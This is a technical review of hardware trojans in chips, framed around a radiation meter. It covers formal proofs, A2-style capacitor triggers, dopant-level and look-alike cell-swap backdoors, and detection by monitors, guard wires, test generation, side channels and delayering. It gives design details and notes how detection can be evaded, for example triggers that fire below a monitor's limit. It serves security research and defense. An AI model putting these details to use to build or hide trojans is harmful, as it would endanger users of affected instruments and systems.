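A proof does not depend on what earlier trojans looked like, which makes it attractive as new ones become easy to write. The obstacle has been the amount of labor proofs require. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. This kind of work used to take experts years.

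The owner doesn't have to trust the AI that writes such a proof. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a proof checker, a small program that people have verified, rejects any invalid proof, and the AI tries again. A Thompson-style attack would have to target the checker, which is a much smaller thing to examine than a language model or a full set of design tools.

Anthropic's proofs also concern compiled code. If the compiler had inserted something that broke a proved property, the proof would fail, so the result doesn't depend on trusting the compiler. Chip designers can do the same by proving properties of the netlist as well as the RTL.

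The proofs are narrow, however. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 test programs, with inputs under 64 megabytes, and rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions. A program can subtract 120 from a radiation count without causing any of these. AI has made proofs much easier to write, but someone still has to decide what to prove.

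Hardware proofs can also run into limits on computing power, because each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states a circuit could be in. Faruque and colleagues used simulation in the GHOST study partly because they judged formal verification impractical for a design as complex as their AES circuit. A simple meter is a more promising candidate for formal proof, especially if its designers keep it small for this purpose.

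### From the layout file to the silicon

Anthropic's proofs assume a model of a RISC-V processor, a type with a public instruction set. If the real processor contains a trojan, it may not behave like the model, and the proof no longer guarantees what the program will do. Proofs about a chip design have the same weakness, because they apply to the design file rather than the manufactured chip. Sisejkovic and colleagues note that equivalence checking and information-flow analysis work on a finished chip only after someone has reconstructed its circuit. Even if the meter's owner proved every important property of the layout file, a foundry employee could still add a gate before the masks are made.

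## How can one added gate hide a backdoor?

In 2016 Yang and colleagues found a way for a foundry to hide a trojan from both tests and inspection. Their design, A2, counts by storing electric charge, so it doesn't need a bulky digital counter. Its trigger fits into one added gate, and one more small gate connects the trigger to its target.

### Counting with a capacitor

A capacitor stores charge, and its voltage rises as charge flows in. A2's trigger contains a small capacitor, Cunit, and a larger one, Cmain, and it taps one of the processor's existing wires. While that wire carries a 0, the small capacitor charges up to the chip's supply voltage, VDD. When the wire changes to 1, a transistor joins the two capacitors, and charge flows into the larger one until both have the same voltage. The larger capacitor's voltage therefore rises by

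ΔV = Cunit(VDD − V0) / (Cunit + Cmain)

where V0 is its voltage just before the wire changed. The formula follows from the conservation of charge: the two capacitors hold Cunit × VDD + Cmain × V0 between them both before and after the transistor joins them. When the larger capacitor's voltage passes a threshold, the trigger fires.

Suppose the small capacitor makes up one tenth of the total capacitance, the supply is 1 V, the threshold is 0.6 V and no charge leaks away. Each time the wire switches, the voltage rises by a tenth of the remaining gap to 1 V, so the first switch adds 0.1 V and the second adds 0.09 V. After n switches the voltage is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.57 V after eight switches and 0.61 V after nine, so the trigger fires on the ninth.

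If the larger capacitor never leaked, nine switches of the wire would set off the trigger even if they were spread over a year, and the customer would soon notice. Capacitors this small do leak, and A2 relies on it. Suppose the larger capacitor loses 0.05 V between one switch and the next. Each switch adds less as the voltage rises, and once the voltage is 0.5 V before a switch, the switch adds exactly as much as leaks away. The voltage then peaks at 0.55 V every time and never reaches the threshold. If the wire switches twice as fast, only 0.025 V leaks away each time, and the trigger fires on the 14th switch. (In a real circuit the leak grows with the voltage, but the effect is similar.) When the wire stops switching, the charge drains away, which resets the trigger.

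The trigger therefore responds to a rapid burst of activity on one wire, so the attacker needs a wire that ordinary programs rarely switch but a special program can switch quickly. Yang and colleagues used one that signals a division by zero. Normal software seldom divides by zero, let alone many times in a row. Many other wires could have worked, since about 3% of the processor's wires were almost inactive when they simulated an ordinary program. They also built a version with triggers on two different wires, both of which must fire before the payload acts, making accidental activation even less likely.

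### The test chips

Yang and colleagues had to make a real chip to test the whole attack. Digital simulators treat every wire as a 0 or a 1 and do not model the charge on a capacitor. Circuit simulators calculate the charge, but they are too slow to run an entire processor for thousands of clock cycles. A customer looking for such a trojan by simulation would face the same difficulty, even with an accurate copy of the altered layout.

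The researchers put both versions of the trojan into an open-source processor and had the chip made in a 65-nanometer process. Both versions worked on all ten chips tested, at each of six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, and neither fired while the processor ran five ordinary programs. Separate copies of the trigger, which the researchers could measure directly, fired after the wire had switched about 7 to 14 times on average, depending on the type of trigger and how fast the wire switched.

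The trigger leaves very small traces. Its power and delay in this table come from simulation, and the processor's power from measurement:

| | Trigger | Processor | Trigger's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 12.8 µm² | 2.1 mm² | 0.0006% |
| Power | up to 0.5 µW | 6.2 to 23.7 mW | up to 0.008% |
| Delay | 1.2 ps | 4 ns clock cycle | 0.03% |

Two of these shares differ from the published ones. Yang and colleagues state only that A2 occupies less than 0.08% of the chip, but the dimensions in their layout picture give a much smaller figure for the trigger. They also mistakenly give the delay as 0.33% of a clock cycle, although 1.2 picoseconds is 0.03% of 4 nanoseconds. The power figure is probably the most discouraging for an inspector, because readings of the processor's power varied by up to 3 µW either way, several times what the trigger draws at its busiest. The researchers also designed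 a digital trojan that does the same job, but it needed 91 cells and about 30 times the area.

The experiment is strong evidence that the trojan works, but weaker evidence that a determined customer would miss it. Five programs are a small sample, and the researchers chose the wire with similar programs in mind. They also did not try other people's detection methods on the chip. They argued that the traces were too small for those methods to detect, which is plausible given the table.

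A2 is also sensitive to temperature. Heat increases leakage, so a hot chip needs a faster or longer burst. Of the ten copies of the smaller trigger, two could not fire when the wire switched 10.9 million times a second, the slowest rate in that test. Yang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could exploit the sensitivity to heat with a trojan that works at the North Pole but not in the tropics. A radiation meter with such a trojan could pass every test in a warm laboratory and still malfunction outdoors in winter.

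### Altering a gate without adding one

A foundry can insert a Trojan by altering the doping of a chip's existing gates, without adding any. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) that swapping the type of impurity in parts of a gate can fix its output permanently at 1 or 0.

Their first example is based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which supplies 128-bit numbers for uses such as encryption keys. Just before the output, the generator scrambles its internal bits with AES encryption. The trojan fixes all but n of those internal bits at values the attacker knows. The researchers tested a version with n set to 32, which leaves about 4.3 billion possible outputs. An attacker who tried a billion a second would get through them in about four seconds, whereas searching every possible output with all 128 bits intact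 would be infeasible.

The numbers still look random to everyone else, because AES produces outputs that seem unrelated even when its inputs differ in only a few bits. They passed the standard statistical tests from NIST, the US standards agency. The generator also tests itself whenever it powers up, but it reduces the result to a 32-bit checksum. A checksum that short can detect a random fault, but an attacker can search for frozen values that produce the correct checksum.

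In the second example, Becker and colleagues altered two gates in an encryption circuit so that their power use depends on the secret key. Every output remains correct, so no test of the outputs could find the change. Someone who knows what to look for can recover the key from power measurements. The researchers evaluated both trojans on layouts and in simulation but did not make a chip.

Neither trojan has a trigger, though Yang and colleagues mention a later dopant design that responds to dips in the supply voltage. A permanent change is a good way to attack a random number generator, since nobody knows what the next number should be, but the first check against a known source would expose a radiation meter that always read 20% low. For an instrument that people calibrate, the trigger therefore matters more than the payload, and A2 is the more worrying model.

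Ordinary pictures of the wiring would not show a dopant change. Yang and colleagues report that other researchers later exposed such changes by stripping chips down to the contact layer, at an estimated 16 times the cost of stopping at the metal. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) calls this possible in theory but extremely difficult in practice for large modern chips. A more recent, related trojan replaces one standard cell with another that looks the same. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) uses such swaps to design a backdoor that gives a program full control of a small processor.

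### Catching the burst

A2 needs a burst of switching, access to a particular wire, and a capacitor. Researchers have built a defense around each.

*On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) describes R2D2, a digital monitor added to a processor using only about 70 gates. The monitor counts how often a guarded wire switches within a fixed number of clock cycles. If the count reaches a limit, the monitor interrupts the processor so that software can check whether anything important has changed. The researchers had a chip made in a 130-nanometer process with both the monitor and their own version of A2. They set the limit at 64 switches in 256 clock cycles, and the monitor raised the alarm when a test program switched the guarded wire rapidly.

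Their trojan was easy to catch, however, because it needed about 180 switches to fire. The monitor restarts its count every 256 cycles, so a burst may be split evenly between two counts. The monitor is therefore certain to catch a short burst only if the trojan needs at least twice the limit to fire, and it cannot catch one that fires at or below the limit. The original A2 fires after 7 to 14 switches. With the limit at 64, an attacker who stopped as soon as A2 fired would never set off the alarm. To be sure of catching a trigger that fires after seven switches, the owner would have to set the limit at three.

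Hou and colleagues argue that a low limit is practical because the guarded wires seldom switch in normal use and a false alarm leads only to a brief check. That seems reasonable for a processor with a few important bits to check. The approach would be harder to apply to a meter, which would need a check that its reading is true.

The monitor also has to cover the right wires, because an attacker who could tell from the layout which ones it covers would tap another. Hou and colleagues propose that the owner choose the wires after the chip comes back from the foundry, using configurable connections, but their own chip didn't include these. *T-TER* also objects that a foundry could disable the monitor while adding the trojan. Hou and colleagues' answer is to test the monitor by running programs that should set off its alarm at a predictable time. To pass, a foundry would have to imitate the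 monitor's behavior, which would take far more circuitry than A2 does.

### Fencing off the wire

The defense in *T-TER* works at the layout stage. The designer marks the wires an attacker would want to reach, and software surrounds them with guard wires so that nothing else can connect to them. The guard wires covered the whole exposed surface of every marked wire and changed the chip's power use and timing by less than 1%. A2 needs so little space that filling most of the chip's empty space would not necessarily keep it out. In the 45-nanometer layouts that the researchers studied, A2 took up 20 of the small slots that hold cells, compared with 1,444 for its digital equivalent, and they found places where it would fit even with 95% of all slots full.

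A foundry could remove or move the guard wires, so the owner has to check them afterward. A missing wire is easy to find, because current no longer flows from one end to the other. The hardest change to detect is a small detour, in which the foundry bends a guard wire just far enough to let another wire past. The owner can look for this by sending a pulse down the guard wire and timing the echoes. The smallest useful detour adds 0.28 micrometers, which delays the pulse by about 1.8 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). The best laser-driven instruments have an error of about 2.6 femtoseconds, so a single reading isn't enough. In simulation, averaging at most 14 readings gave 95% confidence, and 24 gave 99%.

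Nobody in that study made a chip or measured a real guard wire. To use the method, the owner would need access to the ends of the guard wires and equipment that few laboratories have. The method also assumes that everyone before the foundry is honest, that the trojan adds circuitry, and that only a small part of the chip is critical. The last assumption fits a processor with a single privilege bit, but in a meter a false value could enter almost anywhere between the converter and the display, so the designer might have to guard most of the chip. *T-TER* advises against using the method when every wire matters. However, the researchers guarded more than 1,000 connections in an encryption circuit with little effect on power or speed, and a simple meter may not have many more connections than that.

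### Forcing the trigger

Bilgic and Ozev, in *Guaranteed Activation of Capacitive Trojan Triggers During Post Production Test*, try to activate the trojan during factory testing so that it can be detected. They pulse the chip's supply voltage, which opens another path for charge to reach the hidden capacitor. The capacitor then fills regardless of what the tapped wire is doing, so the tester doesn't need to know which wire the attacker chose or what program would switch it. In simulation, the method worked even on the smallest triggers of this kind.

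After supply pulsing fires the trigger, the tester still has to detect the effect. Bilgic and Ozev leave that to existing tests of a chip's electrical properties. Checking the chip's outputs might not be enough because, as Yang and colleagues point out, most software runs the same whether or not it has full control of the processor. A payload that falsifies readings should be easier to detect if the tester feeds in a known signal during the pulse. Supply pulsing is attractive for a buyer because it requires no change to the design and no cooperation from the foundry. But the evidence so far comes from simulation, and the method would not expose a trigger that stores its count in ordinary digital memory.

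An owner could combine all three defenses and still miss a dopant change, which needs no burst, no new wire and no capacitor.

### Later analog trojans

Attackers have more analog trojan designs to choose from than they did in 2016. *SPICED* (2024) describes DELTA, an extension of A2 that generates its own brief pulses and can therefore attach to any wire, including one that switches often. This makes a monitor that watches only rarely switching wires less effective. *LATENT* (2025) presents a method for inserting trojans into analog circuit netlists with the help of a language model and evaluating the results.

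Detection methods now also cover trojans other than A2. In *When Capacitors Attack*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues define a broader class of "charge-domain" trojans, which exploit stored charge or the electrical influence of one wire on another. They model how these effects carry information and use information-flow analysis to look for paths that should not exist. The method found several variants they had put in a small processor design. *SPICED* uses a language model to look for trojans in the netlists of analog circuits. Like other checks on a design, both methods can find a trojan that a designer or vendor added, but not one that the foundry adds later.

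### Triggers in the sensor

An attacker using A2 has to run a program on the processor. That is easy on a shared computer, but a radiation meter runs one fixed program, and its owner may never let anyone install another. The attacker would need some other way to make a wire switch rapidly. Yang and colleagues mention one possibility, a radar that reacts to a certain type of plane, but did not investigate it.

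In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put trojans into the analog part of a sensor, before the analog-to-digital converter. The attacker triggers them from outside with a laser, sound, ultrasound or radio interference and doesn't need access to the instrument's software. Once active, the trojan can hold the reading at a fixed false value, make it follow a pattern the attacker controls, or stop the sensor from working.

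One backdoor design adds a small circuit alongside the normal signal path. The circuit draws almost no current from that path and checks whether the incoming signal has the right frequency or strength for long enough. The required time is longer than a brief factory test, so a tester who happened to use the right signal might still not trigger the backdoor. Another design adds few or no parts. It adjusts existing components so that the sensor turns a high-frequency signal, which it should ignore, into a slowly changing false reading.

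Wang and colleagues tried the trojans on 14 sensors that work on six physical principles. The trigger succeeded more than 95% of the time on average. Before activation, the trojans changed the sensors' drift, background noise and response time by less than 5% on average. The design with the added circuit never fired by accident in their tests. These results are good evidence that the idea works across many types of sensor. However, the added circuit contains far more than A2's single gate and should be easier to find by inspection.

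The defenses against A2 offer little protection here. R2D2 counts how often digital wires switch, and by the time a false reading reaches those wires it looks like any other number. Guard wires can reveal tampering at the foundry, but the attacker Wang and colleagues describe could also be a designer, an assembler or someone who repairs the sensor later. The attacker still has to get a signal to the meter, which would be difficult if it stayed in its owner's laboratory but much easier if the owner had to carry it into the attacker's building to take a measurement.

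## Can testing a finished chip reveal a trojan?

The owner of a finished chip can run it and check its outputs, measure the physical effects of its operation from outside, or read sensors that the designer built into it. These tests don't damage the chip, so the owner can test every chip in a delivery and still use them all. A2's inventors designed it to evade such tests, but a conventional digital trojan is larger and leaves more to detect.

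### Trying inputs

Suppose a trojan in the radiation meter's chip activates only when it receives one particular 64-bit value. Random testing needs 2⁶⁴ attempts on average to hit that value. At a billion tests a second, this takes 585 years, as long as trying every value in turn. A full day of testing has about one chance in 214,000 of activating the trojan. If every chip in a delivery carries the trojan, the owner can split the tests among them, and a million chips would need about five hours on average. Most owners couldn't find a 64-bit trigger this way, but a very rich one could. If the trigger were a 128-bit value, the same million chips would need about 10¹⁶ years.

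Testers have a better chance of finding a trojan if they have a clean netlist, because they can target the seldom-changing wires that an attacker would probably choose. *MERO*, a 2009 paper by Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, describes a program that simulates 100,000 random tests and lists the wires that take one of their two values at most 20% of the time. The program then takes the tests that put the most wires into their rare state, flips the input bits one at a time, and keeps each flip that puts more wires into their rare state. It stops when every wire on the list has been in its rare state at least N times. The researchers mostly set N to 1,000.

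If the trigger needs q wires in their rare states at once, and the wires are independent, the expected number of times it fires is roughly

S = N × p₂ × p₃ × … × p_q

where each p is the chance that a wire is in its rare state. The first wire is in that state N times, and all the others have to join it at the same moment. With N at 1,000 and each p at 0.1, a two-wire trigger fires about 100 times and a four-wire trigger about once. An eight-wire trigger has one chance in 10,000.

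The researchers simulated the method on eight small circuits. On average, the tests found these shares of the trojans:

| Tests | Two-wire triggers | Four-wire triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests for manufacturing defects | 58% | 13% |
| 100,000 random tests | 88% | 72% |
| MERO, about 14,500 tests | 94% | 83% |

MERO's tests set off 93.5% of the four-wire triggers, but many of those trojans went unnoticed because the wrong value never reached an output where the tester could see it.

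The results overstate how well the method works, for two reasons. The researchers picked the trigger wires at random from the list, whereas an attacker would choose the rarest. The circuits were also tiny, with 6,500 nodes at most. *DETERRENT* (2022) reports that on a MIPS processor, MERO's tests fired only 0.2% of the triggers. TARMAC, a program developed after MERO, looks for groups of wires that can all be in their rare states together, and on average it did 71 times better. Chakraborty and colleagues left out analog triggers such as A2's.

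### Processors bought off the shelf

A company that buys a finished processor has no netlist for it. Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *COVERT*, suggest using the netlist of an open-source processor that runs the same instructions. Processors that run the same instructions tend to share rare events, such as a memory access at a misaligned address, so a program that causes the event in the open-source processor will probably cause it in the bought one too.

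The researchers ran ordinary programs on an open-source design and noted which signals seldom changed. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, described the event behind each signal and wrote a program to cause it. A simulator ran the program, and if the event didn't occur, the model received the errors and tried again. The model triggered 24% of the events in the part that fetches instructions when it had only the processor's manual. Stricter rules, a better-organized manual and feedback on errors raised this to 47%.

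Hasan and colleagues then ran about 360 of these programs on two other processors. For this test, they counted events as the rarest if their signals were in their less common state, or changed at all, no more than 5% of the time. The programs caused 253 of the 304 rarest events on the first processor and 86 of 101 on the second. For triggers that need a sequence of events, coverage on the first ranged from about 60% to nearly 100%, depending on the part of the processor.

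The two processors treated as bought were open-source designs run in a simulator, so the researchers could look inside to see whether an event had occurred. A real buyer can't do that, and would also need correct answers to compare with the chip's, perhaps from a second processor. Causing the right kind of event may not be enough. The list of events includes overflow or division by zero, and A2 tapped a wire that signals division by zero. A test program that divided by zero once would not trigger A2, though one that did so in a tight loop might. If a trojan waits for a particular 64-bit number in a register, the buyer again faces 585 years of testing. Hasan and colleagues say that their tests are not complete.

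### Comparing fingerprints

Physical measurements can reveal a trojan even if it never activates. *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal et al., 2007) introduced the main approach. The chips' owner measures the power use, temperature or radio emissions of a few chips and models how much these normally vary, to build a fingerprint of the design. The owner then takes those chips apart to confirm that they contain no trojan, and compares measurements of all the other chips with the fingerprint.

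In power simulations, this method found trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* treats that range as the usual limit for side-channel detection. In a chip with a million gates, that means a trojan of 100 to 1,000 gates. A2's trigger is well below the limit, at about 1/160,000 the size of its processor.

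Better instruments don't remove the limit, because chips of the same design differ. Suppose the power use of clean chips varies by about 2% and a trojan adds 0.1%. The owner can measure one chip a thousand times to average out the instrument's noise, but the chip may draw 0.1% more because its transistors came out slightly different. *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) points out that this variation can hide a small trojan even from an owner who has golden chips.

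One remedy is to compare parts of the same chip with each other, since they went through the factory together. Jain and colleagues describe a version that divides the circuit into segments and measures the power each one uses. A trojan of 100 gates is 0.01% of a million-gate chip but 1% of a 10,000-gate segment, so it stands out more in the segment's measurement. The tester has to know the design well enough to pick segments that should behave alike.

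A dormant trojan draws very little current, so it has little effect on a chip's power use and radio emissions, which mainly depend on current. Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*, sent a radio signal at the chip and measured the reflection. The reflection changes as transistors switch because each has a different electrical resistance when on than when off. The tester can also make the signal stronger or move it to a frequency with less noise.

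The researchers put an AES encryption circuit on ten FPGA boards and used one clean board as the reference. On each of the other nine, they measured the clean circuit and three versions with dormant trojans 20 times each, and all 720 verdicts were correct. The same analysis applied to ordinary radio emissions detected only 15% of the dormant trojans without false alarms. Detecting all of them produced false alarms on half of the clean measurements.

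Nguyen and colleagues then shrank one trigger. The original checked for a 128-bit value and was 0.27% of the size of the AES circuit. A version that checked 64 bits (0.15%) was always detected, but one that checked 32 bits (0.08%) often escaped detection. The size of the payload made almost no difference, because a dormant payload doesn't switch.

Logic testing complements these radio measurements. At a billion random tests a second, the 32-bit trigger that the radio measurements often missed would fire after about four seconds on average. The 64-bit trigger would take 585 years to fire, but it showed up in every radio measurement. An owner who used both methods on a circuit of this size would probably find this kind of trojan. In a circuit ten times larger, however, the 64-bit trigger would be only 0.015% of the circuit, and the owner would probably have to examine the chip region by region.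 A2 would be a problem in a circuit of any size, because its trigger is tiny and doesn't depend on an input value.

### Working without a golden chip

Nguyen and colleagues configured their clean board themselves, and they admit that having one is often unrealistic in practice. If a foundry altered the masks, it has never made a clean copy of the chip. A copy from another factory would be a poor reference, because a different manufacturing process changes a chip's power use and timing. Simulation can provide a reference instead, but it requires the design, and the result depends on the accuracy of the model.

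Agrawal and colleagues' plan avoids the problem as long as taking a chip apart reliably exposes a trojan. If the whole delivery is infected, the dismantled chips show it. If the foundry infected only some chips and the dismantled ones were clean, the infected ones should not match the fingerprint.

Other methods replace the golden chip with an assumption about how clean chips behave. Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, assume that a clean chip's radio emissions form a single group and that a trojan adds a second when it activates. They recorded 1,000 encryptions on an FPGA, used a neural network to extract features from each recording, and estimated the number of groups with a statistical program. They found one group for the clean circuit and two for each of four trojans.

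In those tests, the program put 21% to 50% of the recordings in the second group. The 21% was for a trojan that was active in only about 11% of recordings, so the program must have misplaced many clean ones. According to the paper, a real trojan would appear in perhaps 2% to 5% of recordings, yet the paper's decision rule clears any chip with less than 20% unusual recordings. The method would therefore probably miss such a trojan, as well as any that never fired during the test.

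In *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (2026), the same researchers looked for always-active trojans by analyzing radio emissions over shorter and longer stretches of time. The pattern from a clean encryption circuit changed with the length of the stretch and from run to run, while the pattern from a circuit that constantly leaked the key stayed much the same. An independent oscillator made of 101 gates also stood out over short stretches, but its effect faded over longer ones. The experiment covered one clean design and two trojans. Many clean chips contain something that runs constantly, such as the clock of an analog-to-digital converter, so a trojan-free radiation meter might look suspicious.

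Jain and colleagues describe a more direct method, which uses a laser to find a trojan's memory without triggering the trojan. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so the laser can pass through the back of a chip and show which parts are switching at a given frequency. The tester first runs the chip normally and maps every storage element that follows the clock. The tester then sends alternating 1s and 0s through the chip's test circuitry, which links the designer's storage elements in a chain, and maps the elements that switch in response. Any element that appears only in the first map is not part of the chain and may belong to a trojan. An attacker has good reason to keep a trojan's elements out of the chain, because extra elements there would make the chip fail its factory tests.

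Jain and colleagues say this method requires no knowledge of what the chip does, but Hasan and colleagues object that the tester needs design information to create the test patterns. The method finds only triggers with digital memory, so it misses a single gate that compares 64 wires, which has no memory, and A2, which stores its count on a capacitor.

### Sensors inside the chip

A sensor on the chip can measure a small region more closely than an instrument outside it can. Zhang and Tehranipoor proposed spreading a network of ring oscillators across the chip. A ring oscillator is a loop of gates whose output keeps flipping between 0 and 1 at a speed that depends on the supply voltage. A trojan nearby that draws current lowers the voltage slightly and slows the loop. Ferraiuolo, Zhang and Tehranipoor (2012) tested the idea on a chip made in a 90-nanometer process in *Experimental Analysis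 of a Ring Oscillator Network for Hardware Trojan Detection*.

In a University of Waterloo master's thesis, *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, Pintur (2025) tried ring oscillators on a newer 28-nanometer process. A statistical test separated the effect of a trojan from normal manufacturing variation and classified every device correctly. Pintur used only one benchmark trojan, so the result doesn't show how small a trojan the sensors could find.

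In the thesis, Pintur also tested a method without built-in sensors, feeding random inputs to a design on an FPGA and measuring its power use. The power readings clearly showed when a trojan had activated, which would help detect payloads that leave the output unchanged. But finding the trigger with random inputs was impractical.

The same foundry makes the built-in sensors and the rest of the chip. *Two Countermeasures* warns that a foundry could alter any detection circuit so that it fails to expose the trojan. If the foundry removed an oscillator, the tester would notice the missing reading. The foundry would need an oscillator that still gave a believable reading, but normal variation between chips makes a fairly wide range of readings believable.

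Self-tests have a similar weakness. The dopant trojan in the random number generator can pass a self-test because the attacker knows the test inputs in advance. *Two Countermeasures* proposes choosing the inputs after the chip has been made. The owner could program a secret key into the finished chip that determines the inputs, or a remote system could send different ones for each test. With a 32-bit checksum, an altered circuit would then have about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing by luck. This is a good defense against permanent changes, but a trojan with a trigger can stay dormant during the self-test.

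### What a buyer can do

Waltoft-Olsen, Øverlier and Dyrkolbotn (2025), in *Trojan-Free FPGA Hardware*, reviewed the research from the position of an organization buying finished FPGAs, for example to run energy infrastructure. They found no feasible way for such a buyer to check the chips independently, and concluded that buyers have to trust the vendor. Some methods need a trojan-free reference, and others need design changes that a vendor is unlikely to make for one customer. A laser technique requires taking the chip off its circuit board and often opening its case. Another method uses temperature sensors to establish a baseline for the chip's normal behavior, but if a trojan is active from the start, its effects are included in that baseline.

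The study is a literature review, and its conclusion concerns ordinary buyers. A national laboratory could use several methods that are impractical for a power company, because it could afford the laser equipment, specialists to run it, and enough chips to dismantle some.

However many tests a laboratory runs, someone could design a trojan that stays dormant through all of them, for instance by waiting for a longer sequence of inputs than the testers tried. Correct outputs alone therefore can't prove that an unknown chip is clean. Physical measurement doesn't have this logical limit, because a change to a circuit leaves some physical difference, but the tester needs a good enough reference to recognize it.

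A simple instrument is much easier to test. Suppose the circuit that corrects the meter's readings is designed without memory and takes a 16-bit count, an 8-bit temperature and an 8-bit calibration value. These 32 bits have about 4.3 billion combinations. At a million tests a second, the owner could try them all in about 72 minutes. If every answer was correct, that would rule out any trigger that depends only on the current inputs. The foundry could still have added memory so that the trojan waits for a certain series of readings. But the design has no storage elements, so if the owner found even one with a laser, they would know something was wrong.

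## Can taking chips apart settle the matter?

A trojan can stay dormant through every test, but it usually changes the shapes on the chip. An inspector who opens the chip, photographs its circuits and compares the pictures with the layout file can look for a trojan without knowing what triggers it. The main drawback is that inspection destroys the chip, so the owner has to infer from it whether the other chips are sound.

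### From a chip to a list of differences

A chip's standard cells lie at the bottom, on the silicon, with the wiring stacked above them. An inspector who starts from the top has to strip off every layer of wiring to reach the cells. Puschner and colleagues went in from the back instead:

1. A computer-controlled mill grinds away most of the silicon behind the cells.
2. A chemical, choline hydroxide, etches the remaining silicon until the cells show.
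3. A scanning electron microscope takes several thousand pictures of the exposed layer.
4. Software stitches the pictures into one large image.
5. The software reads the position and type of every cell from the layout file and lines them up with the image. It has to flip the image, which shows the chip from behind, and correct the slight distortion that stitching leaves.
6. It cuts out a picture of each cell and checks whether the cell matches its label.

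The last step checks for added gates and replaced cells. Designers fill the gaps between working cells with filler cells, which do nothing, so an added gate would probably replace one of these. Working cells contain vias, small metal plugs that lead up to the wiring and appear as bright spots in the image. The software therefore searches for bright spots where the layout file lists only filler. To find replaced cells, it uses one cell of each type as a template and flags any cell with the same label that looks different. If two types look much alike, it compares only their via patterns.

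A perfect match proves only that the cells follow the layout file. If a design tool put a trojan in the file, a chip containing that trojan will still match. The pictures also leave out the wiring above the cells, so an inspector who suspects rerouted wires has to photograph those layers too. Buyers of standard catalog chips usually have no layout file to compare them with.

### A test with 40 changes

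Puschner and colleagues tried the method on four digital chips, which one of them, Thorben Moos, had designed earlier. Nobody could add trojans to finished chips, so Moos altered the layout files instead. To imitate an added gate, for example, the file could show filler where the chip had a working cell. Each file contained ten changes, four imitating added cells and six imitating replaced ones. The rest of the team then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

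| Process | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometer chip. The comparison itself took two to five hours per chip. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. The four chips have 3.41 million cells in all, so the 1.5 million figure may leave out filler. At one minute per alarm, a person could check all the false alarms in about nine hours. Dust and debris affected 161 cells, and a clean room would prevent much of that.

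The software found all 16 imitation added cells, even at 28 nanometers. That is a problem for an attacker who wants to use A2, which needs an added gate, although nobody has tried the method on A2 itself. The result for replaced cells, three out of six, is less certain because the sample is so small. The true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Moos also placed the changes at random, whereas an attacker would look for replacements that are hard to see.

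### Cells that look alike

Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images to find out whether the misses came from poor pictures or from the cells themselves. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. For each cell type, they lined up 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed dust and noise. They then scored every pair of types that had the same width but different functions by the share of vias that coincide, so a score of 1 means the two patterns are identical.

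They also repeated the search for replaced cells using the via patterns. Their program flags a cell if another type fits its picture better than its labeled type. It found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first team had missed. False alarms fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nanometers and from 343 to 91 at 28 nanometers. At 65 nanometers, however, they rose from six to more than 5,000, because the program misclassified bright flaws in the images as vias. Checking those at a minute each would take about two working weeks. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods, since they fail for different reasons.

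The perfect score depended on which cells Moos had happened to swap. All four chips contained types that do different jobs but look nearly or exactly the same from the back. Most were opposites:

- A buffer passes a bit on unchanged, and an inverter flips it.
- An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate outputs 1 when they agree.
- A tie-high cell always supplies a 1, and a tie-low cell always supplies a 0.

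The 28-nanometer chip had five pairs of cell types with identical via patterns. One pair, an XOR and an XNOR type, accounted for 5,727 cells, so an attacker would have many places to choose from. The 90- and 40-nanometer chips had one identical pair each. The 65-nanometer chip had none, but its images were so poor that the program would miss about half of the swaps between some similar types. Better microscopes would reduce the noise, but they can't separate two types by their vias if the vias are in the same places.

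Dorschel and colleagues used such pairs to design a backdoor for Ibex, a small processor that uses the RISC-V instruction set. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometer version, or three in a 65-nanometer version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. The replacement cells connect to the same wires as the originals, so the wiring did not have to change. The researchers checked the designs in simulation but did not make the chips.

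This backdoor has no trigger, so a tester could expose it by running a program that attempts something forbidden. Dorschel and colleagues say a version with a trigger would need many more swaps and more skill. In a radiation meter, the first calibration would probably reveal a swap that flipped one bit of every reading.

The remedy is for the designer to tell the design tools not to use cells from the look-alike pairs. For the 28-nanometer library, this meant excluding nine types, which increased the processor's area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. The foundry can still put an excluded cell into the chip, but the design no longer contains any cell that looks just like it. Finding the pairs requires examining each library only once. Dorschel and colleagues also want foundries to design libraries in which no two types share a via pattern.

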